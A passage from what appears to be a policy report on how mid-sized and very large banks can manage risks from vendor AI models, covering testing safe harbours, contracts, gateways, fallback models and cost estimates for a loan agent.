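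Disclosure is more credible if outsiders can check it, but many developers' terms may discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall therefore suggest a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the vendor and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a bank comparing two vendors before a purchase, or a company that sells test results to banks. Banks could still read academic testers' findings, but a safe harbour that also protected customers testing products they buy would be more useful to them, and it is hard to see a good objection to it.

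### A package for each bank

The right combination depends mostly on size and on what the AI does.

| | Mid-sized bank in the example | Very large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Notice, exportable logs and a free exit, requested at renewal | The same, plus audit rights and longer access to old versions |
| Gateway | For the loan agent | For every model that its own programs call |
| Second model | For the loan agent, with people as the fallback for the card assistant | For every important use, running in parallel |
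| Open weights | Rented from a host, if it needs a fallback model | On its own machines, for a few narrow tasks |
| Shared work | Uses common questionnaires and joins pooled audits | Helps to organise and pay for them |

The mid-sized bank should leave the card assistant in Salesforce's software. Wrong answers can usually be corrected, and rebuilding the assistant to get better logs would cost more than the errors do. The bank should not give the assistant access to account records. It should test the assistant through the chat window and save the conversations itself if it can.

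If the loan agent runs in purchased software, however, the bank should move it to a program of its own, which can pin a snapshot, send everything through a gateway and compare the payslip figures in ordinary code. Building the program would take several months of engineers' time. After that, the gateway ($100,000), the second model ($21,500) and about 285 hours of testing ($14,000) would cost roughly $136,000 a year. Finding a harmful change in one week instead of five would justify that annual cost, on the same made-up figures that valued notice of changes at $240,000 a year. At 60 files a day instead of 600, it probably wouldn't, and the bank would do better to have employees check the payslips.

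A very large bank can spread these costs over far more work, so it should build the gateway once and require every team to use it. Its volume also makes open models cheap to run, but it should use them only for tasks where stability matters more than a small gain in accuracy, such as extracting income figures from payslips. For writing software or analysing long contracts, it should keep renting the strongest models and accept less control over them.

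A large bank should also use its bargaining power to negotiate for terms that smaller banks can't get themselves. If it persuades a vendor to publish a dated log of changes to filters and hidden instructions, the vendor can give the same log to every customer at almost no extra cost. The large bank has little commercial reason to insist on publication when a private notice would serve it just as well, so regulators and trade groups would have to encourage it to do so.
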